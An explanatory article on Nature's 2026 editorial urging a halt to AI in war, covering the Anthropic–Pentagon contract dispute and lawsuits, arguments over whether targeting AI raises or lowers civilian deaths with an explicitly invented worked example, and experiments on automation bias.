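# Nature's 2026 call to stop using AI in war until laws are agreed

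## What the editorial said and what prompted it

In March 2026 the scientific journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop the use of AI in war until laws can be agreed" (volume 651, page 282, doi 10.1038/d41586-026-00762-y). The editorial called for armed forces not to use artificial intelligence in war until states have agreed specific rules for it. Okaiyeto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) endorsed the call in *Toward a global convention on AI warfare*, arguing that a technology company can rewrite its own use policy or give in to government pressure. They proposed a narrower ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, with limits on other autonomous weapons, which they consider more realistic than a ban on every military use of AI.

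The editorial came within weeks of two events. On 27 February the US government cut off Anthropic, a leading AI company, for refusing to let the military use its model without restrictions. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

Four premises carry the argument for a halt:

1. Armed forces already use AI in war.
2. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, are not reliable enough for that use.
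3. No international law names AI in war.
4. There is no evidence that AI has reduced civilian deaths.

Hardly anyone disputes that armed forces use AI. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the tasks for which US security agencies use Claude, the model made by his company, Anthropic. Claude was also reportedly used in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. The US military confirmed that it was using "advanced AI tools" in the Iran conflict and said that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in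 Iran conflict*.

The claim about reliability had support from Anthropic, a company that sells such a model. Amodei wrote that frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough", but he was writing only about fully autonomous weapons. The same statement expresses no such doubt about intelligence analysis or planning, and Amodei presented Anthropic's work there as a contribution to national defence. Supporting a halt to all AI in war requires a broader claim, which some scholars make. In *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues point out that large language models are known for erroneous output and may not be ready for anything as varied and volatile as war. This is expert opinion, without measurements to support it. The claim also doesn't apply to a good deal of military AI, since the image-recognition software in a drone is usually a small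 special-purpose program, not a frontier model.

The editorial's legal premise is correct. Okaiyeto and colleagues note that no binding treaty specifically regulates AI in warfare. The general law of war still applies to attacks that use AI, because it covers attacks by any means. But it has no rules about the software itself, such as how well somebody must test it or how long a person must look at its output before a strike.

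The premise about civilian deaths answers the objection that AI makes attacks more precise, so a halt would lead to more deaths. If that were true, the case for a halt would be much weaker. But evidence that AI lowers the toll may be missing because the benefit doesn't exist or because nobody has been in a position to measure it, and its absence doesn't show that AI raises the toll. To support a halt, even a reader who grants all four premises must also accept that armies should leave a tool unused until there are rules if nobody knows whether it saves civilians or kills them. A defender of military AI would put the burden of proof on those who want to take the tool away.

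### From finding a target to assessing the strike

What a halt would actually stop depends on where in military work the software sits. Armies divide up the targeting process in different ways, but its steps are roughly these:

1. Finding. Analysts go through drone video, satellite images, intercepted calls and informants' reports for signs of a possible target.
2. Identifying. They establish what or who it is, and whether it is a military objective at all.
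3. Approving. A commander, often with a lawyer at hand, weighs the expected military gain against the expected harm to civilians, chooses a weapon and a time, and says yes or no.
4. Striking. A crew or a weapon system carries out the attack.
5. Assessing. Analysts look at what the strike hit, whom it killed and whether to attack again.

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and suggests targets or actions, which a person must accept before they are acted on. It is mostly used to find and identify targets, for example by flagging a vehicle in hours of video, matching a phone to a name or ranking a list of buildings. It can also help people decide whether to approve a strike, for instance by estimating how many people are likely to be in a house, and help assess the strike afterwards.

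The value of that acceptance is contested. Okaiyeto and colleagues warn that software that quickly ranks large numbers of targets can push decisions to a pace too fast for people to deliberate meaningfully. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking automation bias. Dorsey and colleagues add that investigators find it hard to audit afterwards how such a system shaped a decision.

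An autonomous weapon system takes over later in the process, selecting and attacking targets without further human action once somebody has activated it. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons by the operator's role, as the Congressional Research Service explains. With a semi-autonomous weapon, the human is "in the loop" and selects the individual target or specific group of targets. A human "on the loop" can monitor the weapon and halt an attack. With full autonomy, the human is "out of the loop".

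A person decides to launch a fully autonomous weapon and approves an area and a kind of target, but the software picks the individual victim. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in 2024, probably the first deaths of this kind. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Castellanos-Jankiewicz also attributes the deaths of three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 to autonomous machines.

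The 2026 quarrel centred on frontier models. In April of that year, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude, or any other frontier model, within autonomous weapon systems. The publicly known uses of Claude look like decision support. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. A ban of the kind under discussion there would leave most decision support unaffected, while the halt to AI in war that *Nature* called for would include it.

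International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict, whatever kind of system an army uses. Its principle of distinction requires armies to attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians. Russell (2022) explains that armies therefore may not use weapons that are by nature indiscriminate. The principle of proportionality prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. The principle of precaution requires armies to verify targets and take feasible steps to reduce civilian harm.

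These duties apply at different points in the process. Distinction depends on identifying targets correctly, which software fails to do if it labels an ambulance as an army truck. A bad estimate of how many people sleep in a building makes the proportionality judgment unreliable, even if the building is a military objective and the commander weighs everything conscientiously. An officer who accepts a long list of suggestions without checking the evidence behind them has done little to verify them.

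### The demand for "any lawful use"

Anthropic and the Pentagon had worked together well before a negotiation between them turned into a dispute. The fullest account is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, which sets out the undisputed facts. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War, had been using Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use for the military were looser than those for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

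In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department then told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy in a memorandum that required an "any lawful use" provision in all the department's contracts for AI services.

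Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) gives a more alarming reading of that memorandum, saying it "apparently" dropped the older requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. The evidence is thin. In April the Congressional Research Service still described the requirement as part of Directive 3000.09, and by law the secretary must notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change to that directive. Even the older requirement was weaker than many people assume, because a commander could meet it by judging the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then chose its own targets.

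Pentagon officials objected to Anthropic's restrictions, arguing that no private company should be able to overrule a lawful use. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said that in a December meeting Anthropic's leaders had wanted the military to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its red lines. Suspicion grew when an Anthropic executive commented to a software vendor about the use of Claude in a military operation. It remains unclear what the executive meant. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

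Amodei told Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. So the two sides also disagreed about how much protection the word "lawful" provides. Dorsey and colleagues asked who gets to interpret the law in a field that moves this fast, and what happens when interpretations differ. They also called Anthropic's red lines quite minimal. The line on surveillance protects only Americans, and the line on weapons might still permit AI targeting systems that stop short of full autonomy.

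On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He said the two threats were contradictory, since Hegseth would be treating Anthropic as a danger to national security and Claude as essential to it. In the same statement he called the partially autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy, said that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too, and offered to help make them more reliable.

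At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk and barred any company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The attack on Iran began the next day, and the US military reportedly still used Anthropic's models in the strikes, according to Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026).

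OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, announced a Pentagon contract within hours of the break. The contract wording in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lets the department use the company's system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. OpenAI enforces its own limits mostly through the technology. The models run only in the cloud, behind safety software that OpenAI operates and can update. They do not run on devices in the field, where they might steer an autonomous weapon. In a statement of 2 March, OpenAI (2026) claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's. Amodei reportedly dismissed the guardrails as "safety theater" in an internal memo. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and began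 amending it.

Whichever company had the better guardrails, the episode shows why *Nature*'s premise about the law matters in practice. A clause that permits every lawful use restrains an army only where the law does, and no treaty names AI. Chatham House made a similar point at the time, arguing that companies and officials were deciding in contract negotiations whether AI may kill without human oversight, while nuclear technology, aviation and research on pathogens all have binding treaties, however imperfect.

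### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth had used two separate statutes against Anthropic, so the company had to bring cases in two courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. It filed both on 9 March.

In San Francisco, Lin suspended one designation on 26 March and struck it down on 27 August. The statute in that case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national-security system, and Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, written by Michael after the public announcements, which warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that once the military has installed a model, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The ban on autonomous warfare was a contractual promise that Anthropic had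 no technical means to enforce. Lin also noted that on 4 March, after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei about a new contract draft: "I think we are very close here." The US District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

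In the other case, the federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon. On 8 April it refused to suspend the second designation, after weighing the financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing important operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation that Lin had accepted a month earlier. The two rulings can both stand because they concern different statutes,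 though the judges reached opposite conclusions about much the same events.

Neither court had to decide whether frontier models are reliable enough for war, a question on which the two sides were closer than their language suggests. Michael wrote in his memorandum that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation", and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic used the worry that such software is opaque and fallible to justify limits on autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon used the same worry to justify getting rid of Anthropic.

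On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

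## Why AI might lower or raise civilian deaths in theory

Anthropic and the Pentagon agreed that frontier models make mistakes. Soldiers make mistakes too, so using unreliable software doesn't necessarily mean more civilian deaths. The number of deaths also depends on how often an army attacks and how careful it is to avoid harming people near its targets. Supporters and critics of military AI disagree more about how armies will use the software than about its capabilities.

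### How AI could protect civilians

The most detailed argument that AI could protect civilians is *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), published by CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military. It draws on CNA's studies of about 2,000 incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and elsewhere. In about half the incidents, soldiers had attacked civilians they mistook for the enemy, whereas the US military in Afghanistan had assumed that its civilian victims were people who happened to be near a valid target. More accurate weapons don't prevent these mistakes, because the soldiers are already aiming at the wrong people.

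Soldiers sometimes misread how people look or behave. One helicopter crew saw two figures digging in a road and suspected they were laying a bomb. The crew had time to move to another angle, saw that they were children and held fire. In other cases, a surveillance team follows the right car, loses it and starts following a civilian car without noticing.

Most deaths near valid targets were also unforeseen. People walked or drove into the area at the last moment, and drone operators missed them because they often zoom in just before firing. Families hid in buildings that the army thought were empty. An army's estimate of the harm may be days or weeks old by the time it attacks, and nobody uses the results of real strikes to correct the statistical model behind it.

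Lewis and Ilachinski suggest starting with four kinds of software:

- an alert when somebody new enters the target area;
- a comparison of the images behind the harm estimate with fresh ones, to catch changes such as extra cars outside a house;
- a warning that the vehicle on the screen is no longer the one the team set out to follow;
- recognition of protected symbols such as the red cross, which are hard to make out through an infrared camera.

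Australia's armed forces have tested symbol recognition in field experiments and found it useful. Better estimates would also help a commander match the weapon to the target, and a smaller warhead may spare people nearby. To check their ideas, Lewis and Ilachinski reviewed the US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, which killed members of a family and an aid worker whom the military had mistaken for a suicide bomber. They thought an alert about people in the courtyard might have given the crew reason to pause, but they were reasoning in hindsight and did not test software on the footage.

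Other proposals reach beyond the single strike. Just Security's *How Iran, Anthropic-DoD Dispute Show the Need for Protective AI*, by a former member of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, suggests continually updated no-strike lists and models of the knock-on harm from hitting, say, a power grid that hospitals depend on. At the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons the US government listed further possibilities in *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020), including munitions that disable themselves and technology that reduces the need to fire at once in self-defence. That last idea addresses a real pattern. In Afghanistan, Lewis and Ilachinski report, some air strikes that began in self-defence went on after the danger had passed. Support for such tools isn't confined to governments: Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a group that campaigns for fewer civilian casualties,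 also sees AI as potentially helpful, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that machines which choose and attack their own targets might one day behave better than soldiers. A soldier who can't tell whether a figure in a doorway is armed may shoot first to stay alive. Because a robot has no life to protect, its designers can make it hold fire when identification is uncertain, even if that means losing the robot. Engineers can also leave out fear and anger, and add sensors that people lack, such as radar that works through walls. Arkin argued that if robots followed the law of war better than human soldiers do, even if they still made mistakes, there might be a moral duty to use them.

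Arkin acknowledged that this was far off. The laboratory's prototype ran only in simulation, and telling fighters from civilians, or from fighters who had surrendered or been wounded, remained a very hard technical problem. Arkin opposed a premature ban but supported a moratorium until such weapons met international standards. This puts one of the best-known defenders of lethal robots fairly close to *Nature*'s position on them. The argument also applies poorly to decision support, because a drone crew on another continent is already out of danger and the officer who approves a suggested target can still be angry.

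Both camps can cite the American cruiser USS Vincennes's 1988 shooting down of an Iranian airliner, which killed 290 people. Arkin attributes it to "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress bend new information to fit what they already expect, and argues that robots need not share this weakness. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) attributes it to automation bias, because the crew trusted the ship's combat system, which had marked the airliner with the icon of a fighter jet, despite hard data to the contrary. If Crootof is right, more automation could just as easily have made things worse.

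### How AI could put more civilians at risk

Critics argue that AI could raise civilian deaths by increasing the number of attacks. Without AI, an army can strike only as many targets as its analysts can find. Software greatly raises that limit, but the people who check the targets have no more time than before. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Inhuman-in-the-loop*, an essay prompted by Israel's use of AI in Gaza, wrote, "Target expansion, not refinement, is the point and outcome of such systems." Dorsey and Moffett, in the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), observe that a strike counts as precise if it hits the intended target. An army can therefore become more precise while attacking far more people and places, some on weaker grounds, such as a vehicle's unusual movement.

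As AI suggests more targets, reviewers have less time to check each one. In 2025 British forces tried out a targeting network called ASGARD in Estonia and said it cut the process from hours or days to minutes, according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). An officer working an eight-hour shift would have 24 minutes to check each of 20 suggested targets, but less than two and a half minutes each for 200. The army could hire ten times as many reviewers or let most of the suggestions lapse, but either would defeat part of the purpose of buying the software. Human Rights Watch argues that an army that creates this time pressure itself can't use it to excuse skipped checks.

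More time wouldn't fix bad data. Article 36, a group that campaigns for limits on weapons, warns in its statement *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* of attacks based on biased datasets. Writers who think AI could protect civilians also describe how such bias could arise. Just Security's contributor points out that armies hold huge amounts of data about their enemies and little about civilians. Lewis and Ilachinski write that the US military treats a visit to a suspected enemy location as a sign of guilt, but has no matching process for noticing visits to places that suggest innocence. Software that learns from such records has plenty of data that can make a driver look like a fighter and little that can clear him. A faulty entry in a shared database can also spoil every suggestion that relies on it, unlike a single mistake by a tired analyst. Human Rights Watch adds that the person reviewing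 the output often can't see that anything is wrong.

People may also review targets less carefully. Renic and Schwarz draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman's account of mass violence, which holds that people lose their inhibitions when an authority seems to have made the decision for them, when killing becomes a routine of small tasks, and when they stop seeing the victims as human. All three conditions plausibly apply to an officer who clicks through a ranked list of targets. Automation bias would add to the problem, though a Carnegie Endowment (2026) analysis notes that people often claim it affects targeting without empirical evidence.

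In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Renic and Schwarz also answer the argument about fear and revenge by noting that much of the worst killing in history was cold and methodical. In the Second Boer War, British forces under Herbert Kitchener measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded, and cleared the countryside of women and children. Taking emotion out of an attack removes pity and hesitation along with rage. Kitchener's campaign involved no software, so it doesn't show that software produces such policies, but it weakens Arkin's case. A robot that reliably carries out orders will carry out an unlawful one unless somebody has built it to refuse, and Arkin lists the military's possible reluctance to allow refusal among the objections to the idea.

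Much of this criticism concerns what armies want from AI, and those who argue that AI could protect civilians largely agree with it. Lewis and Ilachinski wrote that they saw no militaries seeking equipment for its value in protecting civilians. Four years later, the Just Security contributor found no dedicated money for protective tools in the Pentagon's 2026 AI budget of more than $13 billion. The reason may be that these tools save lives by interrupting attacks, for example with an alert about a passer-by, while the military promotes its AI programmes to the public and Congress for their speed. Article 36 concludes that "imagined benefits" in hypothetical scenarios should not outweigh the harm civilians are actually suffering.

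Armies have a selfish reason to avoid harming civilians. Crootof cites a finding that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell, presumably in part because strikes on the wrong people waste resources. Under a 2022 plan, which included instructions to use AI to reduce civilian harm, the Pentagon hired about 166 people to work on the problem. Hegseth later abolished the posts, so the incentive wasn't strong enough to keep the programme going after a change of leadership.

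### A worked example with invented numbers

Strikes can become safer one by one while the war as a whole becomes deadlier. The civilian deaths to expect in a week are:

**deaths = strikes × (error rate × deaths per wrong strike + share correct × deaths per correct strike)**

A wrong strike is an attack on civilians or a civilian building that the army mistakes for a military target. A correct strike is aimed at a valid target but may still kill people nearby. The share of strikes that are correct is one minus the error rate.

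The numbers that follow are invented. An army makes 100 strikes a week, and 10% of them are wrong. On average, a wrong strike kills four civilians and a correct one kills one. The 10 wrong strikes therefore kill 40 civilians and the 90 correct ones kill 90, for a total of 130 a week, or 1.30 per strike.

Suppose the army now adopts software that halves its error rate. Five wrong strikes kill 20 civilians and 95 correct ones kill 95, so the weekly total falls to 115. If the software also lets the army strike three times as often, 345 civilians die each week, even though deaths per strike have fallen from 1.30 to 1.15. It would then be true both that AI made each strike safer and that it raised the weekly toll.

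| Invented case (4 deaths per wrong strike throughout) | Strikes a week | Error rate | Deaths per correct strike | Civilian deaths a week | Deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 10% | 1 | 130 | 1.30 |
| Half the errors | 100 | 5% | 1 | 115 | 1.15 |
| Half the errors, three times the strikes | 300 | 5% | 1 | 345 | 1.15 |
| Same errors, half the deaths near valid targets | 100 | 10% | 0.5 | 85 | 0.85 |
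| Three times the strikes, hurried checks | 300 | 15% | 1 | 435 | 1.45 |

In this example, just over 13% more strikes (1.30 ÷ 1.15) would cancel the reduction in deaths from better identification. Even if the software never mistook a civilian for a target, there would still be one civilian death per strike, so 30% more strikes would bring the toll back to 130.

Most deaths in the example come from strikes on valid targets, so smaller weapons and warnings about passers-by save more people than better identification does. The reverse would be true if wrong strikes tended to hit crowded gatherings and killed 20 people each. Halving the errors would then save 95 lives a week, while halving the deaths near valid targets would save 45. The equation also holds only if the army replaces each wrong strike it avoids with a strike on a valid target. If it called off the five wrong strikes instead, the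 weekly toll would be 110 rather than 115.

Defenders of military AI can reply that faster fighting may shorten a war. If 345 civilians die each week instead of 130, the war must last less than 38% as long to avoid a higher total (130 ÷ 345 = 0.377). A war that would have killed 13,000 civilians over 100 weeks would have to end within 37 weeks.

AI could reduce total civilian deaths by shortening a war. Suppose an enemy has 9,000 real military targets and gives up once they are destroyed. An army that hits 90 of them a week without AI needs 100 weeks, and 13,000 civilians die. With AI, it hits 285 a week and needs about 32 weeks, and about 10,900 civilians die. This reduction depends on the number of targets being fixed. If the software keeps adding people and buildings to the list, as Renic and Schwarz expect, the army keeps striking and the reduction disappears. To avoid causing more civilian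 deaths with AI than without it, the army can make at most 13% more strikes over the whole war.

The enemy may also hide, replace its losses or acquire AI of its own, and any of these could prolong the fighting. But a shorter war might prevent many deaths from hunger or disease, which the equation does not include.

### The missing comparison

To replace the invented numbers with real ones, researchers would have to measure five quantities with and without AI: the number of strikes, the error rate, the deaths per wrong strike, the deaths per correct strike and the length of the war. They would also need a record of what the software did in each case, because picking out a house as a target affects a strike differently from summarising a report about the house.

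The error rate is especially hard to establish because someone has to find out who was killed. If nobody investigates a mistaken strike, it stays on record as a correct one. The United States at first announced that its Kabul strike had stopped a suicide bomber, and news reporting revealed the mistake.

Some of this can be measured even during a war. US and international forces in Afghanistan began tracking civilian harm in late 2008. CNA's analysts calculated a rate of civilian harm, the share of all strikes that harmed civilians. In January 2011 they noticed the rate rising for several types of operation. They alerted the headquarters, which changed its practices, and the rate fell again. But the rate alone wouldn't reveal the danger in the worked example, because it doesn't rise when an army simply strikes more often. It also counts a strike that kills one person the same as one that kills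 thirty.

The effects of safeguards need to be measured because even sensible ones can backfire. Forces in Afghanistan stopped firing warning shots at checkpoints after a few of the shots had hurt civilians. Lewis and Ilachinski report that the change increased civilian harm overall, because soldiers had lost one of their only ways to warn a driver before shooting at the car. An AI alert that seems likely to protect civilians could also fail in unexpected ways.

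Even accurate figures for civilian deaths in a war fought with AI would not show AI's effect, because that requires a comparison with the same war fought without it. Lewis and Ilachinski caution that rates of harm vary with the terrain, the type of operation and whether the enemy deliberately endangers civilians. A campaign in a crowded city will look worse than one in open country, regardless of the software the army uses.

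Civilian deaths also depend on the rules an army follows. The Loop's *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point* reports that Saudi and Emirati aircraft kept more narrowly to military targets in Syria, where they flew under American targeting rules and control, than in Yemen. The toll in Gaza is hard to attribute for the same reason. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* stresses that civilian harm depends on an army's methods, including how many deaths it tolerates, as well as on its weapons.

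Comparing one army before and after it adopts AI can also mislead, because other changes may affect civilian harm at the same time. In Afghanistan, new orders on air strikes and checkpoints, among other measures, cut civilian harm by 20% within a year. If the forces had also bought targeting software that year, its makers could have wrongly attributed the drop to the software.

Nobody can fight the same war with and without AI to compare civilian deaths, but some tests could partly substitute for that comparison. Researchers could run identification software on stored video of past strikes whose victims are known. This would show how well the software recognises people, but not whether commanders who had it would strike more often. An army could detect some of that effect by giving civilian-presence alerts to randomly chosen units and comparing their strikes with those of the rest, but this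 trial would not capture a decision at headquarters to widen the whole campaign.

Either test would also leave out AI's effect on whether a war happens. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, expect AI to influence governments' decisions about whether to fight. If AI led a government to start a war it would otherwise have avoided, that war should be compared with peace, and every death in it would count against AI. Deaths avoided would likewise count in AI's favour if better predictions kept a government out of a war.

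Some critics doubt that counting deaths can settle the matter. Heller, in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), complains that opponents of autonomous weapons don't make clear whether they reject comparisons between people and machines or just expect machines to do worse. Sparrow, in *Robots and respect*, is more explicit, arguing that the ethical case for letting machines choose targets in restricted settings is stronger than critics have admitted, but that there would still be something wrong with it. Someone who takes that view can object to these weapons without *Nature*'s premise about civilian deaths. But the editorial did appeal to those deaths, so its argument depends partly on a comparison that is missing.

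The premise was that there is no evidence that AI has reduced civilian deaths. This is a weaker finding than evidence that AI has not reduced them, which would require a study large enough to detect a reduction. If the invented army's software really does halve the error rate, from 10% to 5%, researchers who investigated 100 strikes with the software and 100 without it would fail to find a statistically significant improvement about three times in four. They would need about 430 strikes in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it, and they would have to establish the truth about every strike. Without a study that large, there would probably be "no evidence" of a benefit whether or not the software worked.

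Still, armies hold the best data and have every reason to publish a clear success, so they would probably have reported any large benefit from the tools they already use. The lack of such reports is much weaker evidence against protective tools that armies have hardly tried.

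## What experiments on people and models have found

Experiments can supply part of the missing comparison. Researchers can deliberately give people wrong advice and count how many accept it, or present a language model with the same crisis many times. The results help estimate how often software might lead an army to attack the wrong target, but they don't show whether AI raises or lowers the toll of a war.

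### People who take advice from a machine

The largest experiment covered about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave them seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy. In most rounds an adviser then offered an opinion, and people could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI program or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in training. They randomized whether its opinion was right.

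People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice was random and there were only two choices, so it agreed with them about half the time. People have little reason to drop an answer the adviser has just confirmed, so they probably gave way in nearly half of the disagreements. They deferred most to a human analyst when the adviser was said to be well tested, but more to the AI when it was said to be still learning.

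People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to follow its advice. Their estimated chance of switching after AI advice peaked at 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn liken this pattern to the overconfidence of beginners in other fields.

These figures measure reliance rather than error, because the advice was right as often as it was wrong. The participants also had little skill of their own to rely on instead. In the practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing hidden, they correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, barely better than chance.

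Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found that future officers were less likely than young civilians to be misled by wrong AI advice. They gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft's wings and tail. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to the wrong answer in an estimated 8.3% of cases, compared with 18.2% for the young civilians. Cadets were also nearly twice as willing to change their answer for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, while the young civilians treated the two almost the same.

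Kahn and colleagues suspect that military training explains the gap, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The civilians took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and AI became far more familiar in between. The cadets' low error rate is also based on only 20 mistakes. Still, the study is one of the few experiments on automation bias in people who will command soldiers, and its results are fairly encouraging.

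People also make mistakes when they distrust a machine and reject its advice despite good reason to accept it, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues count rejections of correct advice in about 45% of the easy AI rounds in both groups, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. The figure is probably inflated. For the cadets, it comes from 516 rounds, about as many as all their easy rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include people who kept an answer that was already right.

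Crootof attributes the USS Vincennes disaster to automation bias, but Kahn and colleagues cite it as a case of algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's combat system correctly identified the airliner as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output. The case is poor evidence for either bias as long as scholars disagree about what the system showed.

### Random advice on whether to kill

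*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two simulated drone missions in which people were far easier to sway. One had 135 participants at a university and the other had 423 online. In each round, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol on each image marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot gave its opinion, and participants chose again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

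The researchers had reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. The robot introduced itself as fallible, and its opinions were random. Even so, when it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time in the university experiment and 67% online. They reversed their decisions about whether to kill at similar rates. In the rounds where the robot disagreed, accuracy fell from 72% to 54% at the university and from 65% to 41% online. Because it disagreed in only half the rounds, accuracy over the whole task fell about half as much. A plain machine that answered through a text box swayed people almost as much as one with a humanlike body or manner.

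More reassuringly, participants who had first identified civilians were less willing to change their minds than those who had first identified enemies.

These people gave way much more often than the cadets, partly because the studies counted differently. Holbrook and colleagues looked only at disagreements, while the West Point rate also covers wrong advice that repeated a mistake the cadet had already made. The tasks also differed in a way that matters for targeting. The cadets could compare the aircraft with the guide, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to rely on, and those who felt least sure of it were the most likely to give in.

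An analyst who can replay a video is in much the same position as the cadets, while an officer who sees only a name and a score is closer to the people in the drone experiments. Time pressure can put the analyst in the officer's position, because a video doesn't help anyone check a suggestion if there is no time to replay it.

Holbrook and colleagues caution that their task doesn't resemble real military procedures and that future studies should include soldiers. Officers might do better than the participants because they train for their work, can ask colleagues and may have to justify a strike afterwards. But they might do worse because targeting software usually makes its suggestion first, so they may never form an independent view. In all these experiments, people committed to an answer before they heard the advice. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review in which people made more automation-bias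 errors with consistently accurate software than with software of varying quality. If that holds in war, a good targeting system would make its users less likely to catch its rare mistakes, and tests with random advice would miss this effect.

People seem warier when a machine gives moral advice. *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of ethical decisions in the military, compared a robot adviser with a human one. Participants advised by the robot often questioned whether a program could understand right and wrong, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None reported following it blindly. But people may not notice when they defer to a machine, so their own accounts are weaker evidence than a count of changed answers.

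### When advice improves decisions

The AI advice in these experiments had little chance to help because it was right only half the time. It did correct some mistakes, and Holbrook's participants were more likely to reverse a wrong answer than a right one. But random advice could only lower the overall accuracy of people who were already right about 70% of the time.

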